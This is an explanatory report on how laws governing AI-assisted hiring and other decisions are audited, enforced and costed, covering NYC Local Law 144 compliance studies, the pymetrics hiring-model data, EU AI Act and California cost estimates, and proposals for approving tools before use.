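Researchers can check whether employers obey a law on AI advice without waiting for a lawsuit. They can list employers and check each one, including those that nobody has complained about. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, suits this kind of study because employers that use certain hiring software must publish the results of a bias audit on their own websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

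### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways for a tool to qualify: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

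The law would apply to an employer that bases 40% of its decision on a match score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample. It would not apply to a second employer that buys the same software but weights the three criteria equally, even if the same applicant gets the same score from both. Colorado's rules, by contrast, presume that a score mattered once the recruiter has looked at it.

Local Law 144 requires an employer to have an independent auditor test any covered tool every year. The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selected, then divides each share by the highest one. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer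 with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. DCWP's slides for auditors limit this duty to applicants who live in the city. An applicant may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

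### A search of 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

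The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool was outside the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or never have heard of the law. It might have paid for an audit and not published the results, or posted them where the students did not look. Employers may also send notices by email or post, so the students, who did not submit applications, could have missed them.

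Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that published audits but not the employers that were required to. The 18 published audits would represent 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6% if 300 did. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

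Much depends on how employers themselves read the law. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but outsiders could not check without knowing how much weight recruiters gave the software. Some employers posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on such tools, which does not by itself exempt them. Another said it used the tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behavior, but applicants benefited only if its recruiters were fairer than its software.

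Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's penalties, since even at $1,500 a day these total only $547,500 a year. Of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found, nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

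### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. The results look less favourable than those the students collected, since 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8. However, the audits do show that some employers publish unfavourable results.

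A ratio above 0.8 may not mean much either. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could change the results. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

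For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, while the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. By this calculation, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That is a worst case, because the unknown applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

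The audit might not describe the employer's own hiring. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and a reader often cannot tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Some audits used invented applicants with scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually give every group a similar result, even if the actual tool would not.

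*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some of the weakest audits may therefore be lawful.

It is also hard to tell whether employers repeat the audit each year. Gerchick and colleagues found a follow-up report from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. The city keeps no central collection of reports, and some employers or auditors posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the evidence needed to compare them.

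### The Comptroller checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received two in that period, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website. DCWP had told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

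The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public helpline. Only 3 of their 12 calls reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one 311 caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. Even if the helpline had handled every call correctly, it would probably have produced few complaints, because applicants who get no notice rarely know about the tool.

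DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

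This re-check is good evidence that enforcement is weak, but it is a poor guide to how many employers break the law. The violations are only potential, and several may involve the same company. The 32 companies also came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits and so had at least tried to comply. Nobody re-checked the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

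The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, train its staff, monitor whether employers repeat their audits, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCWP said it lacked resources and had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

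The point about resources is reasonable, since finding out how much weight a company gives a score could take days of interviews. But the point about evidence is weak, because an agency that depends on complaints will see little evidence if most of them never reach it. The Comptroller had also suggested easy-to-find leads, such as federal discrimination cases that name a hiring tool or its vendor. In an August 2026 legal briefing, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's audit as the main development under the law.

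### Government bodies that report on themselves

New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a later audit by the same Comptroller. The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were reporting more thoroughly, using more AI, or both.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) avoids some of the problems in New York. Public bodies describe each tool on a standard form, and the government publishes the forms on one website, so anyone can count them. The standard was voluntary when it began in 2021, but in February 2024 the government announced it would become mandatory for central departments. Departments did not submit records right away. Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official who worked on the scheme, told the Open Government Partnership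 that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their records.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the number of records passed 70 in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that it had reached 125 by spring 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated collection by a private organisation, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

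The government also says that by the end of 2025 it had published a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. That is a 100% publication rate for known systems, but the departments compiled the list of known systems themselves. The list left out tools identified after March 2025 and those of arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers. The guidance also allows exemptions, for example where publication might harm law enforcement or help people cheat. The Government Digital Service says the records give it "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, but such a list cannot establish that.

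The scheme is also limited to tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's February 2026 answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). If a benefits office has no record for a program that ranks claims, it may have broken the rules, claimed an exemption, or decided that the ranking does not significantly influence its staff. This is another case of null compliance, although a central website makes a missing record easier to notice.

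### Four million applications to one vendor

Researchers need a vendor's own data to see how its software treats applicants, because websites and public registers cannot show this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics shared them voluntarily, under an agreement that protected its confidential information but gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

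Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants.

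Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. That ratio of 0.90 looked acceptable, but pooling applications for different jobs can hide discrimination. If one job's model recommends 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, equal numbers of applications to each would produce a pooled ratio of exactly 1.

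Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as federal guidelines do. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people, and those with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group for each position, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed. Local Law 144's guidance appears to let auditors merge data across positions and employers, so an audit that followed it could have missed these disparities.

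The true extent may be larger, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where too few did. But adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that a test serves a business need. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for the public, overstates the findings in saying that the tools "increase racial bias", because the study did not compare the models' choices with those the same employers would have made without them.

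### Rejected everywhere

The researchers also followed individual applicants across several employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others. The researchers' own calculation allowed for this, and the share of applicants rejected every time was still higher than expected for every number of applications they examined.

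One cause is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications. In rare cases two employers shared a model, so an applicant got the same score from both. But when the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful person passed 52 of them. Within a realistic range of jobs, people would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to cut the risk of failing everywhere to 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

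It is less clear that using a single vendor caused the repeated rejections. Some applicants may have been weaker in ways that most employers care about, in which case separate human recruiters would also have rejected them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict, but the researchers had designed the fictitious applicants to be similarly appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so the experiment cannot show how often separate employers would reject the same real person. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

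### The recruiters are missing from the data

The pymetrics records show whom the model recommended, but not whom the employers interviewed or hired, or whether recruiters looked at applicants the model had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and nobody could read them all. This assumption is plausible for large employers. For smaller pools, they cite research in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom software had ranked in the bottom half.

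Some employers also saw the results as a yes or no, while others saw three colours or five grades. A recruiter who sees an applicant in the fourth of five grades may react differently from one who sees "do not recommend", but the researchers could not measure this. New York's scope test depends on how much weight each employer gave the output, so even with 4.2 million recommendations, they could not have determined which of the 156 employers met it.

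The data end before the city began to enforce Local Law 144, so they cannot show whether the law changed anything. They also come from one vendor that used games, and a tool that reads résumés may behave differently. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms.

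### Wording, enforcement and missing data

Some of the failures come from weak enforcement, and a diligent, well-funded DCWP could have fixed them under the existing law. It could have answered the helpline properly, found the potential violations in documents that were already public, and followed up leads from federal cases. Most of these failures would be cheap to correct.

Even with better enforcement, a missing audit would have been hard to interpret, because the law's wording makes coverage depend on how a company uses its tool internally and doesn't require an employer to declare that it considers the tool exempt. The wording is also the reason that data can be pooled and that audits are scattered across hundreds of websites. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer claims to use it. The EU's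 AI Act takes a similar approach to hiring software. A rule this broad would cover the employer that gives three criteria equal weight, but it would also make companies pay for audits of scores that their recruiters barely look at.

Even a better law, well enforced, would leave some information missing. Applicants can refuse to state their race, and no audit can recover how a rejected person would have performed in the job. Local Law 144 also does not require anyone to record how the recruiter uses the score. A legislature could partly close this gap by requiring employers to log each recommendation and the final decision, but, as with Ana and Ben, nobody could tell from the log how far the software had influenced the recruiter.

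## Estimates of compliance costs

Published estimates of what AI laws cost businesses range from a few thousand euros per system to more than ten billion euros a year. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how many systems a law covers and what companies would have done without it.

### How economists build an estimate

The basic calculation is simple:

cost of a duty = number of organisations × hours of work for each × hourly wage × share of the work they would not have done anyway

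Economists usually estimate the cost of the first year, when companies write notices and adapt their software, separately from the cost of work that recurs every year. They may then add outside costs such as auditors' fees.

Estimating compliance costs can involve a lot of guesswork, as California's estimate for its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) shows. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) prepared the estimate for the state's privacy agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. They started with the 52,326 businesses that California's privacy law covers. They did not know how many of these the ADMT rules would affect, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and averaged the three results. They assumed that each business would need four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour. That comes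 to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business, and about $835 million in total for the first year.

The highest scenario costs four times as much as the lowest, and averaging the three scenarios is equivalent to assuming that the rules affect 58% of the businesses. Behnke and colleagues used their judgment to estimate the hours, based partly on what industry experts had told them about other duties in the same package. Their estimate allows for existing systems, such as the web forms through which consumers already opt out of the sale of their data, but they did not separately calculate what businesses would have done anyway. They also expected some companies to be complying with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. They assumed that costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of the first year's, or $125 million to $250 million.

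### California before and after the rules were narrowed

The ADMT rules were part of a larger package that Behnke and colleagues estimated would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. The ADMT rules accounted for about a quarter of that total. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.0 billion, changes to existing privacy rules for $369 million and risk assessments for $207 million.

In the same document, Behnke and colleagues put the $3.5 billion into a model of California's economy, in which businesses respond to lower profits by investing far less. In the model's first year, the state's economic output falls by $27 billion and employment falls by the equivalent of 98,000 full-time jobs. An opponent of the rules could quote these much larger figures accurately and still mislead people about what a business would pay to comply.

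In May 2025 the agency narrowed the package, partly by no longer covering software that only "substantially facilitates" a human decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the agency then cut its ten-year cost estimate for the package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Some of that saving presumably comes from exempting employers whose recruiters look at a score before they decide. Applicants to those employers will not get the notices and explanations that the earlier draft would have given them.

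In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency considered a cheaper version of the ADMT rules but rejected it as less effective. The agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) puts the first-year cost of that version at between $286 million and $1.1 billion, about 20% less than the original proposal.

### The European Commission's estimate

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission took its cost figures from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it had commissioned from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study estimated the hours that each requirement would take for an average system and multiplied them by the average wage in the information and communication sector.

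| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Developer |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Developer, if it does not already follow good practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | Deployer |

The Commission left out accuracy and robustness because developers have to make sure their products work anyway. It reduced the sum of the first three costs by about a third to allow for other work that developers would do without the law. That left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4% of the €170,000 that it assumed an average system costs to develop. (The Commission rounds this up to "4-5%".)

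To estimate a total for Europe, the Commission applied that percentage to €65 billion, a high forecast of AI investment in 2025. This gave about €3 billion if the law covered every system. The Commission then assumed that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which lowered the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million. Outside certification would add about €100 million, but developers of hiring and credit software would mostly avoid this cost because they can assess their own systems.

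The Commission calls these figures maximums because a company that already meets a requirement pays nothing extra for it. But its comparison with the GDPR is less reassuring, as it cites a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year, and 16% more than €50,000.

The official total also leaves out human oversight, which may well be the largest compliance cost for decision-support systems. The Commission expected oversight to take about a tenth of one employee's time, or about one minute per recommendation for an employer that receives 10,000 a year. Every deployer bears this cost annually, while the other costs arise once for each system. If 500 employers used the same hiring software, its developer would spend about €7,000 once, and the employers would together spend almost €4 million every year on oversight.

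### The dispute over €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon published a far higher figure. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that the Act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits in his example.

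CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the researchers behind the official study, replied that Mueller had misused their numbers. The five costs in the table add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. CEPS thinks he multiplied 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic supports this, because the forecasts for those years add up to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

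CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of the total. That correction reduces the estimate from €31 billion to €3.1 billion. CEPS also pointed out that only a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements would pay the full 17%. Using the Commission's figure of about 4% instead lowers the five-year total further, to roughly €0.7 billion, partly because that figure leaves out the cost of human oversight.

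CEPS was defending its own work, but its first objection is plainly right, because the AI Act never applied its main duties to all AI. The 10% share is harder to defend. The Commission admitted it could not estimate the cost precisely, because legislators had not yet decided which uses were high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the share in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the definition of high-risk systems was so broad, and he asked for a substitute assessment.

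Mueller's estimate of €400,000 for a small business depends on whether the business already has a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. CEPS had estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller seems to have added the highest set-up cost to one year of maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. A medical device manufacturer probably does, but a start-up that sells a résumé screener may not, so its costs could be far above an average of €7,000.

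Neither estimate can be tested in Europe yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems.

### Savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it estimated savings rather than costs. Its proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and Council initially puts these savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

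The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for presenting a count of savings alone as a cost-benefit analysis. The centre, a research institute, says the Commission could have compared the benefits of postponing the high-risk rules with the risks to people in the meantime. It adds that companies that had already prepared for the original date might have to pay to adapt again.

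One of the larger savings, €222.75 million a year, came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission and national governments would encourage training instead, and the calculation leaves out what this would cost them.

Under the original Act, a developer that considered its system exempt from the high-risk rules had to register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement, a change that would save much less but matters more for oversight. It estimated the saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which is less than the pay of two or three investigators in many countries. In New York, researchers could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the law. The EU database would at least have shown authorities which developers claimed an exemption.

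These figures are for the Commission's proposal, which differs from the law that legislators adopted in July 2026. For example, the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. The Commission's better-known claim of about €5 billion in savings for businesses by 2029 covers its whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity law.

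### Colorado's missing estimate

Colorado's legislature had an estimate of its new ADMT law's cost to the state, but not of its cost to businesses. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the state would spend $56,286 on consulting the public and writing rules in the first budget year, and nothing in the next. The nonpartisan staff expected the attorney general's office to investigate violations with its existing employees, and assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach the courts.

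The analysts had very little time. Colorado Legislative Council Staff described their first version, dated 4 May, as preliminary "due to time constraints". A day later, the Colorado JBC Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) cut the required appropriation from $100,403 to $46,190 because of new information from the Department of Law. (The $56,286 also includes employee insurance and similar costs that the state pays from another part of its budget.)

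For the rules that followed, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft's publication in the state register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The page does not record whether anyone did. California's system is more reliable because an agency there must prepare an assessment, even if nobody requests one, whenever it expects a rule's economic impact to exceed $50 million in a year.

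In October, Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Without one, he argued, it was difficult to judge whether businesses could be ready by 1 January 2027. He asked the department to publish an analysis and use it to decide how much time businesses should have and which duties the rules should include. He also wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules, or in stages.

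The Chamber has an interest in delay, but its complaint is reasonable. The attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before the law was due to apply. California's experience suggests that an official estimate might have contained a lot of guesswork, but businesses and privacy groups could have challenged the guesses. The Chamber, which represents more than three million businesses, could also help by asking some of them what they spend on reviewing decisions.

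### The cost of reviewing 10,000 rejections

The cost of human review depends mostly on how many decisions people have to review. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year with the help of a ranking tool, 2% of them ask for a review, each review takes 30 minutes, and the reviewer costs $50 an hour. The 200 reviews would take 100 hours and cost $5,000 a year.

10,000 rejections × 2% × 0.5 hours × $50 = $5,000 a year

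If the law required a documented review of every rejection, the share reviewed would rise from 2% to 100%, and the cost to $250,000. The reviews would take 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time employees.

The share of people who ask for a review could be very different. If it were 0.2%, the appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth case, reviews would cost the employer $500 a year. If it were 12%, the appeal rate when private Medicare insurers deny advance approval, they would cost $30,000. A low share may only mean that few people know they can ask for a review, in which case a clearer notice would raise the cost of complying with the same law.

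The cost of reviewing everything also depends on what the employer already does. If its recruiters already study each application for half an hour and need only two more minutes to record their reasons, the extra cost is about $17,000. An employer that bought the software to avoid reading the applications would pay the full $250,000.

This affects whether employers in Colorado choose to collect evidence of an independent review, which can keep a decision outside the law's duties, or accept that the law applies. An employer whose managers already interview every candidate can collect that evidence cheaply. For the employer in the example, accepting that the law applies would usually be cheaper. Even if each of the 10,000 required disclosures took three minutes to prepare, the disclosures and the requested reviews would together cost $30,000. That excludes legal advice and the risk of penalties,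 but these would have to be very large to justify spending $250,000 to avoid the duties.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Some costs hardly change with the number of decisions. An employer has to write a notice, train a reviewer and set up a way to receive requests whether it rejects 100 people or 10,000. The next table uses the same assumptions about reviews and adds a first-year set-up cost of $27,300, the middle of California's estimate per business.

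| | 100 rejections | 10,000 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $27,300 | $27,300 |
| Reviews on request | $50 | $5,000 |
| Total per rejection | $274 | $3 |
| Reviews of every rejection | $2,500 | $250,000 |
| Total per rejection | $298 | $28 |

Set-up accounts for nearly all of the small employer's cost, while the large employer's cost depends almost entirely on how many rejections someone reviews. Reducing the number of reviews therefore mainly helps large firms. A legislature that wants to help small firms should instead offer them ready-made notices and procedures, or exempt them as California does.

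European figures also show that the same cost is a heavier burden for small companies. A cost of €6,500 is about 9% of the €69,000 that an average European company with fewer than ten employees adds to the economy in a year, but only about 0.01% of the €71.6 million that an average large company adds. The Commission replied that large companies also have to pay most of these costs again for each new system, and that many systems are custom-built for one customer. This helps explain why the costs do not simply shrink with company size, but a small firm still has much less money to pay them.

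A New York City bias audit is another largely fixed cost. Auditors generally negotiate prices with each client, so there is no reliable average price. A hypothetical $20,000 audit would cost $2 per applicant for an employer with 10,000 applicants and $200 per applicant for one with 100. Employers that share an audit based on pooled data would each pay less. An employer deciding whether to comply would weigh the price against the chance of a penalty, which is low if the city rarely looks for violations.

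### Costs that businesses do not pay

Undetected errors also have a cost, but official estimates rarely include it. In the same illustrative example, suppose that 100 of the 10,000 rejections are mistakes and that a reviewer notices half of the mistakes she examines. Reviewing every rejection would correct 50 mistakes, at $5,000 per correction. If 20 of the people wrongly rejected are among the 200 who ask for a review, reviewing only those 200 cases would correct 10 mistakes, at $500 per correction, and leave 90 uncorrected.

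Whether correcting a mistake is worth $5,000 depends on the decision. When an employer wrongly rejects an applicant, somebody else usually gets the job, so much of her loss is that person's gain. The loss to society is the difference in how well the two applicants would have done the work, plus the unfairness if the software keeps rejecting the same kind of person. When an insurer wrongly stops paying for a patient's care, no other patient gets that care instead. If UnitedHealthcare was wrong to stop paying for Gene Lokken's care, as his estate alleges, the mistake cost his family far more than $5,000.

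Estimates of business costs also leave out the time of the people affected. If each of the 200 applicants who ask for a review spends three hours finding documents and writing to the employer, they spend 600 hours, six times as long as the reviewers. An employer could reduce its costs by making the request form longer, and this would count as a saving in the official calculation. The Jacques Delors Centre makes a similar point about the EU database: dropping registration saves each company €100, but may make it more expensive for consumers to get information and for authorities to enforce the law.

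Benefits are harder to measure than costs because there is no record of what a mistake would have cost if a reviewer had not prevented it. Behnke and colleagues could not quantify the vast majority of the benefits they expected from California's package. The exception was a reduction in cybercrime, for which the FBI publishes loss figures. They valued that reduction at $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years.

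That average is nearly nine times the $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses that Californians reported to the FBI in 2023, so it is plausible only if most losses go unreported, losses grow very quickly, or both. It also comes entirely from the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. When the agency finished the rules, IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reported that the agency expected the benefits to be much higher than the costs. That may be true of the package as a whole, but the 2024 assessment put no value on any benefit of the ADMT rules, such as a job applicant learning why software marked her down.

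The European Commission cited an estimate by researchers for the European Parliament that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the economy by 2030. That is almost 600 times the Commission's highest estimate of the cost of complying with the high-risk rules. However, the researchers compared common rules with differing national rules, so their estimate does not measure the value of catching a bad recommendation.

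Some benefits have no agreed monetary value, and a law may treat them as rights that companies must respect whatever the cost. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that would become unprofitable if its developer had to stop it from discriminating against women. The AI Act would then reduce economic activity, and the Commission accepts that loss for the sake of equal treatment.

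The people who supply the evidence also influence what officials count. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports 512 responses to its call for evidence on the digital package. Companies and business associations sent 63% of them, NGOs 9.4%, trade unions 2.2% and consumer organisations 1.6%. Companies can report how many hours their staff spent on documentation, but rejected applicants cannot report being scored by software if they never learned that it happened.

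## Proposed rules and political positions

Proposals for governing AI advice differ mainly in when someone must produce evidence about the tool. Some reformers want the evidence before anyone uses the tool. Others would require it every year, after a complaint or only in court, and would ban the tool for a few uses regardless of the evidence. American politicians do not divide neatly by party. Republican legislators have written some of the strictest limits on AI in health insurance, while Colorado's Democratic governor backed a halt to state AI laws.

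### Evidence before anyone uses the tool

After surveying 41 policies, Green concluded that governments should stop relying on officials to catch an algorithm's mistakes case by case, and proposed "institutional oversight" instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions and that any planned human oversight will work. The agency would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated people's fundamental rights.

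Green's proposal is partly about who gets blamed for bad results. When a rule permits any algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision, the vendor and the agency can blame that person, who is often a junior official with no say in buying the tool.

A stricter argument for testing tools in advance is that no reviewer can repair a faulty prediction. People should not use a tool that predicts worse than they do, or override one that predicts better. On this view, testers don't need to see the tool's code. A Pennsylvania court accepted this in 2012, when a man convicted of murder objected to DNA evidence from a program called TrueAllele because its code was secret. The judges said scientists could test the program's reliability without the code.

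This argument is strongest when the reviewer has no information that the tool lacks. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. In 50 of the cases, the official knows a relevant fact that the tool lacks, and she is right in 45 of them while the tool is right in 20. In 200 others, she disagrees with the tool without knowing anything extra, and she is right in only 80. If she always followed her own judgment, she would be right in 785 cases, fewer than the tool alone. If she overrode the tool only when she had the extra fact, she would be right in 825. The call screeners in Allegheny County could do this because they had spoken to the callers, but a recruiter with only a résumé usually cannot.

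Predictions about what a person will do may need a further test, because accuracy alone does not make it fair to deny someone a benefit. One proposal would allow such predictions only if they relied on the person's own past actions, and only if she could have known that those actions might count against her. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire about the risk that a patient will misuse painkillers, would fail because it gives a woman a higher score if she was sexually abused as a child. COMPAS would also fail, since its fuller assessment covers family background. But this test would exclude useful information, including a defendant's age, one of the better predictors of reoffending. The objection to using background facts is also not specific to AI, since Wisconsin's judges may consider some of the same facts without software.

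Approval in advance can keep a good tool out of use while officials rely on judgment that nobody has tested. The evidence may also be hard to get, because a tool's effect on real decisions appears only once people use it. A trial on a random share of cases would help. But approving a tool for one use does not prevent people from using it for another. The opioid questionnaire was meant to identify patients who needed closer observation, and some doctors now use it to refuse treatment. Developers also update their models often, so an agency would need a rule about which changes require a new approval.

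### Regular audits

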